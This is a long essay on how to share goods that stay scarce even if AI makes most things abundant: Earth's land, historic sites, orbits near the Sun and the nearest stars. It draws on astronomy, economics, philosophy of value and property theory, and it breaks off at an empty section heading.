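# How to share Earth, the Solar System and the nearest stars when AI has made most other things abundant

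## What can abundance not supply, and how scarce is it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers expect it to make labour and manufactured goods nearly free, and to carry industry from Earth to the planets and then to other stars. There would then be enough matter and energy to make every living person rich by any present standard. But a few goods would stay scarce because there is only one of each or very few: Earth with its living world, its historic places, the orbits close to the Sun, and the stars that spacecraft can reach first. Economic growth does not settle how people should divide these goods. That question requires economics and political philosophy, as well as astronomy to count what there is to divide.

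### Where the abundance would come from

The usual argument for expecting abundance is that AI will speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort, measured roughly as the number of human researchers needed to match AI's contribution, would grow at least 25-fold a year if the trends at the time continued. The computing power for running AI systems was multiplying by about 2.5 each year, and the efficiency of the systems by about 10. Soon after AI research effort equalled human effort, it would be far larger. The paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, followed by very fast industrial growth. Shortages of electricity, chips or data could slow this down, but a delay of a few decades would not much change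 the problem of how to share what remains scarce.

Energy is a better guide to the end state than money. In a podcast conversation with Wiblin, the researcher Carl Shulman starts from the sunlight that reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere, about 2 × 10^17 watts. Capturing 5% or 10% of it would give each person around a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines become as efficient as biology, a million watts would run 50,000 brains' worth of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots around the clock for each person.

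Shulman is not worried that people without wages would be poor in such a world, because governments already redistribute a noticeable share of what their countries produce. If output rose a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, their citizens would be hundreds of times richer than today. This assumes that citizens keep some political influence and that human claims to property survive the transition.

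### A generous share

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for something leaving Earth today to ever reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light sent now will never arrive at galaxies that are currently more than 16.5 billion light-years away. (A light-year is the distance light travels in a year.) Ord multiplied the volume of the reachable sphere by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube of space a million light-years on a side. This gave 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounded to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

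Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among 8.3 billion people gives each person 2.4 galaxies, or 240 billion stars at 100 billion stars per galaxy. The population figure is a United Nations projection for 1 July 2026, reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month, about 1% less.

The number of stars is less certain than the number of people. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains 10^21 to 10^23 stars, and the figure used here, 2 × 10^21, is near the bottom of that range. *A Map of the Universe* gives the same figure, from a separate calculation, for the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. If people never left the Milky Way, each person's share would be about 12 stars, or 24 if the galaxy has 200 billion stars, the rounder figure that *A Map of the Universe*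 uses.

Travel speed matters much more than any of these uncertainties. Reachable distance grows in proportion to speed and volume grows with the cube of distance, so Ord finds that spacecraft limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Each person's share would drop to 240 million stars. (All of this also assumes that the standard model of cosmic expansion is right and that nobody else has got there first.)

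People don't need to hand out everything, though. An *abundant good* is one that people can make or find in such quantity that everyone can have a great deal of it. A *generous share* is the large portion of abundant goods that each living person could receive while most of the reachable universe stays free for other uses. If people set aside 1% of the reachable galaxies for those now alive and left the other 99% for later generations, or for purposes no one has thought of yet, each person's share would be 2.4 billion stars, or 2.4 million if ships managed only a tenth of light speed. There is also no great hurry, since Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of range.

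Whether someone would be dissatisfied with 1% depends on what they want. People have *satiable preferences* when each addition to their resources satisfies them less than the last, and their total satisfaction has a ceiling. As a toy example, let a person's satisfaction from x stars be x/(x + 1), where 1 is complete satisfaction. One star gives them 50% of the maximum and twelve give them 92%. With 2.4 billion stars they fall short of the maximum by less than one part in 2 billion, so a hundred times as many would add practically nothing. The formula is invented, and nobody has measured how much satisfaction people would get from owning stars, but any curve that levels off at a humanly plausible amount of resources gives a similar result. The exceptions are people whose aims grow in step with resources. Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, for instance, would consider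 half the universe half as good as all of it.

Even if stars were divided very unequally, they would be abundant for people who can travel between galaxies, but much less so for anyone who cannot or will not go that far. The online essay *If the stars were given out today* divides them in proportion to present wealth. Across the whole reachable universe, each dollar of wealth brings 4.4 million stars, and people who own less than $10,000 (39.5% of the population in the essay's figures) still average about 3 billion each. Within the Milky Way alone, it takes about $4,500 of wealth to get one star. The same people then average 0.16 of a star each, while Elon Musk, with a fortune of $432 billion at the time, gets about 100 million.

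### What stays fixed

A *non-replicable good* is one that no amount of labour, energy or technology can produce more of, because people want that particular thing, place or rank. Its supply can be fixed for four reasons, and some of these set stricter limits than others.

*The thing is unique.* There is only one Earth, the planet where humans and all other known life evolved. Solar-powered industry could build space habitats with many times Earth's land area, and these might be better places to live by most measures, but they would not add to the supply of Earth.

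*Its history is unique.* Marble and skilled carving would cost almost nothing after transformative AI, so anyone who wanted a Parthenon could have one. But nobody could manufacture a hill in Athens where people have built, worshipped and fought for thousands of years. A perfect copy may or may not satisfy most visitors, but for those it would satisfy, the Acropolis is replicable.

*Its position is limited.* Orbits close to the Sun are alike, and no one is likely to love a particular one. They are scarce because there is less room nearer the Sun, with only a quarter as much at half the distance. This scarcity is gradual, since an orbit slightly further out is only slightly worse. Earth and the Acropolis, by contrast, have no close substitutes.

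*Its rank is limited.* Only one star can be the first that people reach. Even an infinite supply of stars would not change this, because the limit is logical. People can ease it by adding more titles, such as the first to reach a particular star or the first to settle one, as they have done with sporting records. But people may value the new titles less than the old one.

A good can be scarce for several of these reasons at once. Earth is a unique object with a unique history. The Alpha Centauri system is scarce because of its position, a few light-years away when most of the galaxy is tens of thousands of light-years away, and because of its rank as the nearest star system to ours.

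### Costly goods and positional goods

A good is non-replicable if a thousand times more labour and energy would not produce more of it. A high price is a poor sign of this. Some goods that economists have described as permanently scarce are non-replicable by this test today but would be replicable after transformative AI.

*What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) recounts a distinction that the economist Roy Harrod drew in 1958. He called satisfactions that could reach everyone "democratic wealth" and those that only a minority could ever have "oligarchic wealth". His examples of oligarchic wealth included a home in the choicest part of New York, fine old masterpieces, and mansions with private parks that need a large staff. Robots would make the mansions, parks and staff available to everyone, but still only a minority could have the old masterpieces and the best addresses in New York.

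AI could also create new scarcities that look similar. The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that scarcity will move to a "relational sector" of goods that people value because a human made them or because of where they came from. New hand-thrown pots, for example, are costly because they take human hours to make, but people could choose to make more of them, particularly if they no longer had to work for a living. They are easy to confuse with non-replicable goods, such as a pot that a particular potter threw in 1650, because buyers value both for their provenance.

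The best-known treatment of the subject, economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), introduced a different term, "positional goods". In the chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership. He never defined the term precisely, and scholars have since used it in several ways. Tyssedal reconstructs the original concept as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

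That broad category includes goods under a physical limit, such as natural landscapes and Old Masters, and goods under a social limit. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, sorts the socially limited goods into two groups: those that people want as signs of distinction, which lose appeal as they become more widely available, and those that get worse through congestion as other people use them. Hirsch's examples of crowding include a suburb that loses its open country when another suburb is built beyond it, and a little-known tourist destination that becomes overcrowded once tourists discover it.

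Transformative AI would remove many of Hirsch's limits, leaving only the permanent ones. Tyssedal points out that some of the limits are temporary, since people can build another road or return farmland to nature. An economy able to build millions of habitats could keep supplying quiet suburbs next to open country for as long as people wanted more.

In everyday use, "positional good" has also acquired a narrower meaning, which is more helpful when fixed supply has its own name. In this sense, a *positional good* is one that people value for its rank compared with what others have, such as being first or nearest. Every positional good is non-replicable, because only so many people can hold a given rank. But a non-replicable good need not be positional. Someone who wants to live in the valley where their grandparents are buried may not care how it compares with where others live.

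Hirsch's analysis does explain why general enrichment fails to help with either kind. In his account, when demand for a fixed good exceeds supply, people can crowd in and make the good worse, bid against each other, or face more hurdles to getting it, as when employers ask for ever longer education for the same few senior jobs. With bidding, as Tyssedal explains, access depends on where a person stands in the distribution of income and wealth. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer, the order of bidders stays the same, so the same people can win the same houses at a thousand times the price.

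### Earth's surface

Land is the easiest of these goods to measure. The UN Environment Programme's *Global area allocation for food production* lists 149 million square kilometres of land and 361 million of ocean. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, that is 1.8 hectares of land each, a square about 134 metres on a side, and 4.3 hectares of ocean.

Not all of the square is habitable. According to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024), glaciers cover about 10% of the land, and deserts and other barren ground cover a further 14%, which leaves about 1.4 hectares per person. UNEP's chart puts barren land at 19%, which reduces the habitable area to 104 million square kilometres and each person's share to 1.25 hectares.

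Farms take up 48 million square kilometres, or nearly 0.6 hectares for each person. If AI made it possible to grow food in factories or in orbit, most of this farmland could become forest or gardens. Technology might make deserts habitable too. But all the land on Earth comes to only 1.8 hectares per person, and that share would fall to 1.5 hectares by 2058, when the UN projects a population of ten billion.

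Land is hardly scarce as living space. Shulman mentions that Singapore houses about 8,000 people per square kilometre. At that density all of humanity would fit on roughly a million square kilometres, 0.7% of the land, and the rest could be wilderness. But a person's share of Earth is tiny compared with the other shares. Someone who could own 2.4 billion stars could have less than two hectares of humanity's home planet, and better spacecraft can increase only the number of stars.

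The average also leaves out most of what people care about in land. A hectare of Greenland's ice sheet is no substitute for a hectare of Aegean coast, so giving everyone an equal area would not give them equal shares. At historic places, people mostly want time to visit, so area is the wrong measure. A site that admits 20,000 visitors a day, every day of the year, would need more than 1,100 years to let in everyone now alive once. Better transport and free holidays would lengthen the queue but would not raise the daily number much, because visitors would still wear down the stones and crowd the paths.

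Earth's capacity to shed heat is also fixed. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so past a certain point more industry would warm the planet whatever its source of power. Shulman expects this to become the binding limit on energy use on Earth, and suggests that states might hold heat quotas, perhaps in proportion to population. This limit is also a strong reason to move heavy industry off Earth.

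### Sunlight and the places near the Sun

The Sun's output is known accurately, and the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets its standard value at 3.828 × 10^26 watts. An equal share for 8.3 billion people is 4.6 × 10^16 watts each.

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) for the first time in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. That is an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts, so one person's share of the Sun's output would be about 2,400 times what all of humanity uses now. Demand rose by 1.7% in 2025, according to Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). At that rate, humanity's total demand would take more than 450 years to reach one person's share.

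Very little of this light reaches Earth. The planet catches the light crossing a disc of area πR², out of sunlight that has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where R is Earth's radius (6,378 km) and d is its distance from the Sun (149.6 million km). The fraction it catches is R²/4d², or about 1 part in 2.2 billion. That amounts to 21 million watts per person, including what the atmosphere, forests and oceans need. All the light that falls on Earth equals fewer than four people's shares of the Sun's output, so leaving the planet its natural sunlight would take very little from the total to be divided.

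Sunlight is easy to share because it can be divided into any amounts and one watt is as good as another. The places to collect it are not equally good, because those closer to the Sun need less equipment for the same energy. At Earth's distance, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts, so a person would need 34 million square kilometres of collector to gather a full share, more than a fifth of Earth's land area. At a tenth of that distance, sunlight is a hundred times stronger, so the same share would need only 340,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Germany.

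Computers closer to the Sun can also exchange messages faster, because the distances between them are shorter. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the full width of Earth's orbit but only 100 seconds to cross an orbit a tenth as wide. There is a limit to how close they can be, since they have to get rid of their own heat. Collectors near the Sun also block light from places further out. If all 8.3 billion people put their Germany-sized collectors at a tenth of Earth's distance, the collectors would completely surround the Sun, leaving everything further out, including Earth, in the dark.

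### The nearest stars

Astronomers have a nearly complete list of the Sun's neighbours, thanks largely to the European space telescope Gaia. Reylé and Jardine (2021), in *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era*, counted 339 systems within 10 parsecs (about 33 light-years). A system is a star or similar body and whatever orbits it, including other stars. Reylé, Jardine and colleagues (2023), in an update with the same title, revised the count to 336 systems, containing 371 stars, 85 brown dwarfs (bodies too small to shine as stars do) and 85 confirmed planets. González-Payo, Caballero and colleagues (2026), in *Characterisation of all known multiple stellar systems within 10 pc*, call the list the most complete available and deleted only three entries.

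That is one system for every 25 million people. Most of these systems are not much like ours. Reylé and Jardine estimate that about 61% of the stars and brown dwarfs are M stars, which are small, red and dim. González-Payo and colleagues count only 26 single stars in classes F, G and K, the broad group that includes the Sun. That is one for every 320 million people.

The number of known planets will certainly rise, and Reylé and colleagues expect planets to eventually outnumber everything else on the list. Finding them doesn't increase the supply, because they already exist.

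Nearby stars are not scarce as sources of energy. If 25 million people shared a dim star with a hundredth of the Sun's output, each would get about 1.5 × 10^17 watts, three times their share of the Sun's output. Being close to Earth and being early are scarce, however the starlight is divided.

People would have to go more than 9,200 light-years out before there was a star for everyone. If stars filled space as densely everywhere as they do nearby, the number within reach would grow with the cube of distance, and 8.3 billion stars would lie within 10 × (8.3 billion/371)^(1/3) ≈ 2,800 parsecs, or 9,200 light-years. The actual distance is greater because the Milky Way is a flat disc, and a sphere that size would extend beyond it into nearly empty space.

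We can assume, as a round figure, that the density of stars falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light-years) above or below the middle of the disc. A column through the disc with a base of one square parsec then holds about 2 × 300 × 0.089 ≈ 53 stars, where 0.089 is the local number per cubic parsec. Beyond a few thousand light-years, the number of stars within a given distance of the Sun grows only with the square of that distance. A circle around the Sun therefore needs a radius of about 7,000 parsecs, or 23,000 light-years, to take in 8.3 billion stars. Stars are packed more densely towards the galaxy's centre, and if their density doubles for every 6,000 light-years in that direction, the radius shrinks to about 19,000 light-years. We round this to 20,000 because the inputs are too rough to justify more precision. For example, a disc 50% thicker would reduce the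 radius by about a fifth.

The same model gives the intermediate distances.

| Distance from the Sun | Stars within it | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 33 light-years | 371 | one star for 22 million people |
| 330 light-years | about 330,000 | one star for 25,000 people |
| 3,300 light-years | about 140 million | one star for 60 people |
| 20,000 light-years | about 8.3 billion | one star each |
| The whole Milky Way | about 100 billion | 12 stars each |
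| All reachable galaxies | about 2 × 10^21 | 240 billion stars each |

At a tenth of light speed, a ship would reach any star in the first row within about 330 years. Someone whose star lay at the edge of the 20,000 light-year circle would wait 200,000 years.

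## Would a perfect copy do instead?

Fixed supply matters less if people will accept a substitute. An economy that could reach other stars could also build a replica of Earth, fill a space habitat with forests and beaches, or run a simulation of ancient Athens that feels like the real city. Earth receives 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the Sun could light about two billion replicas, or one for every four people.

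The case for copies assumes that a place matters only for what people can experience and do there, and that a good enough copy offers the same experiences and uses. If both assumptions are true, nothing of value is scarce. Philosophers have mostly attacked the first assumption, and psychologists have tested whether people behave as if it were true.

### Does it matter where a place came from?

The philosopher Robert Elliot wrote *Faking Nature* (1982) in response to mining companies that promised to restore the dunes they dug up. He argues that even a perfect restoration, one that close inspection could not detect, would leave something missing. People value a wild place partly because it is natural, meaning roughly that human activity has not modified it. Restoration can bring back the plants and animals but cannot give the place that history.

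Elliot compares restored nature to a forged painting. Someone who expects a Vermeer for their birthday and receives an exact replica of a lost one has good reason to be disappointed, even if nobody could see the difference, because they wanted a painting by Vermeer. If a thief secretly swapped a real Vermeer for a perfect replica, the owner would lose something of value without noticing.

The same paper describes a wilderness lover, John, in three situations that match the possible substitutes for Earth. In one, a machine feeds John the experience of hiking through spectacular country. In another, he walks through a plastic forest. In the last, the trees and animals are real, but people put them there after a strip mine had destroyed the original forest. John believes each time that he is in untouched wilderness, and Elliot thinks he is cheated each time, though to very different degrees.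 The restored forest has far more value than the plastic one. On this view, a habitat with a living forest would be much better than a simulation but still worse than Earth.

This argument applies to less of Earth than it may seem to. Farms take up nearly half of the habitable land, and Elliot accepts that most rural landscapes are already far from natural, so replacing a wheat field with a copy would lose little naturalness. Elliot also treats naturalness as one of many values, and thinks other considerations can outweigh it.

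*Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature* (Light 1998) rejects the comparison with forgery and distinguishes malicious restoration from benign restoration. A company that promises a new forest as an excuse for felling an old one acts very differently from volunteers who repair land that others ruined. A replica Earth could be benign, because it could be built without damaging the original and its residents could know they were living on a replica. Elliot's argument then supports only the narrower claim that people who get the replica get less than people who get Earth, but that is enough to make Earth scarce.

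Origins can also matter for things people made. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared slaves in the rebel states free. An identical pen would write just as well, but Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value Lincoln's pen for its own sake, and that the world would be worse if someone destroyed it.

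Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that this can't be right on any of the usual accounts of what it means to value something for its own sake. If the pen is valuable, it is because it helped to free people, which was valuable only because their freedom was. So the pen gets its value from something else, which "for its own sake" excludes. Tucker concludes that the pen has sentimental value. It stirs the feelings of people who care about Lincoln, and is valuable for them in the way that an old trophy or a friend's letter is valuable for its owner. Tucker does not consider such value unimportant, and admits that the argument may not apply to a forest untouched by humans.

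Sentimental value makes things harder to divide than the kind of value Kagan describes. If the pen adds value to the world just by existing, it does so no matter who owns it, which is a reason to preserve it but not to give it to one person over another. Sentimental value does create competing claims, because people want to hold the pen or stand on the Acropolis, and some want this much more than others.

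### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something better. In Cohen's view, someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a slightly finer one values the beauty in the first statue but not the statue itself. The same reasoning would count against dismantling Earth to build somewhat nicer habitats out of its rock.

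The bias has limits, which Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses as a bonus added to the value of whatever already exists. Suppose a statue is worth 100 and its bonus is 20. People should keep it if the replacement would be worth 110, but swap it if the replacement would be worth 130. Bader objects that the new statue will also get a bonus once it exists. Before a swap for the statue worth 110, people stand to lose 120 and gain 110. Afterwards, they have a statue worth 130 with its bonus instead of one worth 120, so they should be glad of an exchange they were right to oppose.

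Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, doubts that valuing things for their own sake leads to Cohen's bias. A sandcastle may be valuable for its own sake, but nobody has a duty to keep it standing forever. Someone who lost one of Princess Diana's dresses but gained another of equal value might have little to regret. Cohen's principle also has trouble with restoration. If someone could recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* only by destroying a later imitation, the principle would favour the imitation, because it is the one that exists.

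Some of the cases that make Cohen's view attractive have a simpler explanation. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that historical significance can itself be a source of value. If so, a copy of the Acropolis is worth less than the Acropolis, and we don't need a special bias towards existing things to explain why people should keep the original.

*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) traces the bias to psychology instead. People become attached to the things they live with, even things of no particular value, and losing them hurts. After a loss, people usually grieve, then go through a period of transition, and only then become open to something new. Quigley thinks the disposition is worth having, because people who are always ready to exchange what they have for something better are unlikely to be content.

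If attachment is the whole explanation, the demand for Earth could shrink. Children born in a habitat would become attached to the habitat, and after a few generations hardly anyone might miss Earth. But people can become attached to a place without having lived there. Quigley notes that people can come to know in rich detail things that vanished before they were born, and habitats would presumably have a great deal of film of Earth. Even if the attachment did fade, that would not make the original loss harmless, just as a friend's death is still a loss after the grief fades.

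### Could a copy give the same experience?

One defence of copies concerns only how things look. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* describes the philosopher Gregory Currie's view that an original and a copy differ aesthetically only if someone can perceive a difference. Elliot answers that undetectable copies exist mainly in philosophers' examples. Elliot had long admired a stand of mountain ash, a tall Australian eucalypt, before discovering that people had planted it after a fire. A more expert eye would have seen this at once from the trees' even size and spacing.

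Transformative AI would weaken the objection that copies are imperfect for buildings and paintings, since machines could presumably reproduce a temple down to the grain of the marble. A rainforest is harder to copy because it contains thousands of species that depend on each other, and the copy has to keep working for centuries after it is finished.

Even a flawless copy gives a different experience to visitors who know it is a copy. The builders could hide the truth, but they would then be treating the public as John's captors treated John. Copies give the same experience only if "experience" excludes what visitors believe about where they are, and visitors plainly care about more than experience in that sense. The argument for copies therefore doesn't prove that nothing of value is scarce. Most people might still be happy with a copy, but that depends on what people are like.

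### What people choose

Young children already treat some objects as irreplaceable. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), by the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom, describes experiments in which children saw a "copying machine". It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice slipped in a matching object from behind. According to a post on the website Significant Objects (2010), 43 children aged three to six took part, and when the machine "copied" a stretchy toy man, they chose the duplicate 62% of the time.

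The children behaved differently when the object was the toy or blanket they slept with. A quarter refused to let the machine copy it, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Hood and Bloom also showed six-year-olds a metal goblet. Those told that it was special because it was made of precious metal valued a copy just as much, while those told that it had belonged to the Queen valued the original more. So the children preferred an original only when its history mattered to them.

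Adults make similar distinctions about art. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of the five experiments in George Newman and Paul Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2011). In one, 180 people valued two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half were told that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and tended to give the paintings similar values. The other half were told that one artist had copied the other, and put an especially high value on the original and an especially low value on the copy.

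*The Vanity of Small Differences* examines whether people prefer originals for their rarity or their history. Rarity cannot explain the result with the bridges, because both groups were told there was only one of each painting. In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They thought the bronze was worth much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand instead of leaving the work to machinery, but this made far less difference for the furniture.

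Earth formed naturally, so the evidence on natural objects is more relevant to it. For *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes exact copies. Each person rated one object and its copy on how much each was worth, how much they would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum. The average ratings, out of 100, were as follows.

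| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Sweater owned by John F. Kennedy | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Copies of the bone and the rock received between 53% and 62% of the originals' scores, with no reliable difference between the two countries. The countries did differ over objects connected with a particular person. Americans marked down the copied sweater by nearly two thirds and Indian respondents by less than a fifth, a drop small enough to be chance. In a follow-up, 609 people answered questions only about money, and each respondent's favourite living celebrity replaced Kennedy. This time Indian respondents also clearly preferred the original sweater, but the two countries still differed.

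I would not apply these percentages directly to a planet.

The respondents were online workers imagining objects, and their answers about something like a moon rock may not apply to places where people live. When asked about money, they may also have guessed what other people would pay. Adler (2023) argues that authenticity in the art market is a fiction that its participants have agreed on. If so, demand for originals could disappear if they stopped agreeing. That may well be true of auction prices, but it doesn't explain well why a four-year-old wants the same blanket back.

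Lascaux, in south-west France, is the best-known case of a copy replacing a historic place. The French government closed the painted cave to the public in 1963 because visitors' breath was damaging the pictures. A replica of the main galleries opened nearby in 1983 and a fuller one in 2016, and they have attracted hundreds of thousands of visitors a year. So people will travel to see something they know is a copy. But these visitors couldn't choose the original, so their numbers don't show that they like the replicas as much. The replicas also stand on or beside the hill that contains the real cave, which may be part of their appeal, and a replica in orbit would lack that connection.

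Copies do have the advantage that people can handle them. The teachers surveyed in *Science museum educators’ views on object-based learning* thought authentic objects made visitors more enthusiastic, but said many of these objects were too vulnerable to use in lessons.

### Wanting to be ahead

No copy can satisfy a wish to have more than other people. *Is More Always Better?* (1998), by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, measured how common such wishes are by surveying 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. About half preferred earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. Relative position mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holiday time. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden in 2007, where people cared a lot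 about their relative income and cars but much less about relative leisure and car safety.

These answers probably overstate how much people care about rank for its own sake. People who earn more than others can outbid them for houses in the best places, so someone could choose the $50,000 out of prudence, whatever the survey said about prices. It is also easier to give up half a salary when the salary is imaginary.

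Still, the desire for rank would become more prominent in a rich world because growth can't satisfy it. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that people's need to feel superior to others might be insatiable, unlike the needs they feel regardless of what others have. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would have left to strive for once machines could do all useful work, and relative standing is one possibility he considers.

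### What copies leave scarce

Most goods attract more than one kind of demand. The table distinguishes between demand that copies or close substitutes can meet, demand they can't meet, and the wish to outdo others.

| Good | Copies or substitutes can supply | They cannot supply | Only a wish to have more than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Living space, scenery, a mild climate, perhaps working ecosystems | The planet where life evolved, untouched wilderness, a family's home valley | Owning a larger estate than anyone else |
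| Historic places | The look of a site, and the chance to study and touch it | Standing where the events happened | Having a site that others may not enter |
| Orbits near the Sun | The same energy from larger collectors further out | Short delays between a great many machines | Being closer in than a rival |
| The nearest stars | Starlight, planets and raw material | An early arrival and easy contact with Earth | Being able to say that one's star is the nearest |

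Copies reduce competition for the originals only if some people are fully content with them. Someone who thinks a replica is 60% as good as Earth will still try to get a piece of Earth. The reduction therefore depends on how many people stop competing, which an average rating doesn't show. In the study by Gjersoe and colleagues, American ratings of the copied painting averaged 39 with a standard deviation of 30 points, so people disagreed widely about what a copy was worth.

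If half of humanity were content with copies, the others could have 3.6 hectares of Earth's land each instead of 1.8. If 99% were, the remaining 83 million people could have 180 hectares each, and a historic site with room for 20,000 visitors a day could admit all of them in about 11 years, whereas admitting everyone would take more than 1,100. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, and it could change as generations grow up elsewhere. Building good copies early would be a cheap way to find out.

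A pure wish to have more than others deserves no weight in deciding who gets what. If ten people want the largest estate on Earth equally badly, one will be satisfied and nine won't, whoever gets it, so the wish gives no reason to choose one person over another. If some want it more than others, counting the wish would reward the most competitive people and encourage everyone else to become like them. The economist John Harsanyi thought that ethics should generally give everyone's preferences equal weight, but he excluded envy and malice. Wishing to outrank others is milder than malice, but it also requires someone else to have less.

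It is often hard to tell a wish to have what others can't from a better one. A useful test is whether the person would still want the good if everyone else had one just like it. Someone who loves a valley because their grandparents are buried there still would, but someone who wants it because the neighbours can't have it would not. Explorers who hope to be first to reach Alpha Centauri may fall in between, since they may care about the achievement, or about seeing what nobody has seen, as well as about beating the others.

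A fair division should give full weight to people's fear of falling behind when rank brings power. If a company with the closest orbits could out-compute everyone else and use this to dominate markets or win wars, people further out would have good reason to object even if they cared nothing for status.

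## Who already has a claim to these places?

Earth has 8.3 billion residents, nearly 200 states, and an owner for most of the land that anyone wants, while Alpha Centauri has none of these. A *cosmic claim* is a recognised right to a portion of space resources, whether or not anyone has reached them. Nobody yet holds one to any star, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory beyond Earth. Sharing Earth more equally would mean taking something from people who already have it, while sharing the stars would only mean deciding who gets them. Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to natural things, and most of their theories have different implications for Earth and the stars.

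### Taking what nobody owns

John Locke gave the classic argument for first possession in "Of Property", a chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that God gave the Earth to everyone in common, but that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. Someone who gathers acorns mixes that labour with them and so makes them their own. Gatherers don't need everyone else's consent, since they would starve while waiting for it. But Locke held that people may take only as much as they can use before it spoils, and that they must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Someone who takes a long drink from a river, for example, wrongs nobody, because a whole river remains.

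Taking a distant galaxy is like drinking from the river, because it would leave enough and as good for everyone now alive. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, all 8.3 billion people could take two each and 3.4 billion galaxies would remain. The limit on waste is harder to meet, since nobody could use a whole galaxy.

Whoever takes Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, leaves more than 300 others within 33 light-years, but all of them are further away. Locke recognised this kind of problem on English commons, which nobody could enclose without the other commoners' consent, partly because the remaining land would not be as good for them as the whole had been. Taking land on Earth even more clearly fails to leave others something as good, because people have already taken nearly all the good land.

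It is also unclear how much a person can claim through labour. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole universe. Someone who mixes their labour with a thing may lose the labour rather than gain the thing, just as someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and does not come to own the sea.

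Nozick also describes an argument that would undermine every land title on Earth. Suppose Zoe is the first person to find no land left. Yusuf, who took the last plot, left Zoe without enough, so he had no right to it. But then Xenia, who took the plot before that, left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully take, so she had no right to hers either. The same reasoning applies back to the first person who took a plot.

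Nozick avoids this by weakening Locke's condition. People may take a thing, even if that leaves others nothing to own, as long as the others are no worse off for losing the freedom to use it. Takers can compensate them if necessary. On this view, people without land may have no complaint, because private property has made economies so much more productive.

The weaker condition still rules out some monopolies. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if the others dried up after they acquired it. Earth is like that water hole today, because people can't live anywhere else for long. But transformative AI would weaken this protection. Nozick sets the baseline so low that only something like a catastrophe would take people below it. Once everyone could live comfortably in a space habitat, losing access to Earth might no longer take them below the baseline.

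Nozick's most relevant example for the nearest star is someone who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. Nobody is worse off at first, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so the finder's title may have to weaken. By this reasoning, if one ship reached Alpha Centauri ten years before a rival already on its way, the first crew could keep the system to themselves for about ten years. After that, they would be depriving the rival crew of something it would otherwise have had.

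In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Otsuka (2006) presses G. A. Cohen's objection that Nozick compares people's situation only with the meagre life of hunting and gathering they would have if nobody owned land. Nozick's test therefore allows whoever arrives first to take every opportunity for improvement and leave the others barely better off than hunter-gatherers. Defenders of first possession can reply that the prospect of ownership encourages people to explore and invest. That is a fair reason to reward the first crew to reach another star, but a weak reason to give anyone a lasting title to Earth, since no reward can bring more of Earth into existence.

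### Equal shares of what nobody made

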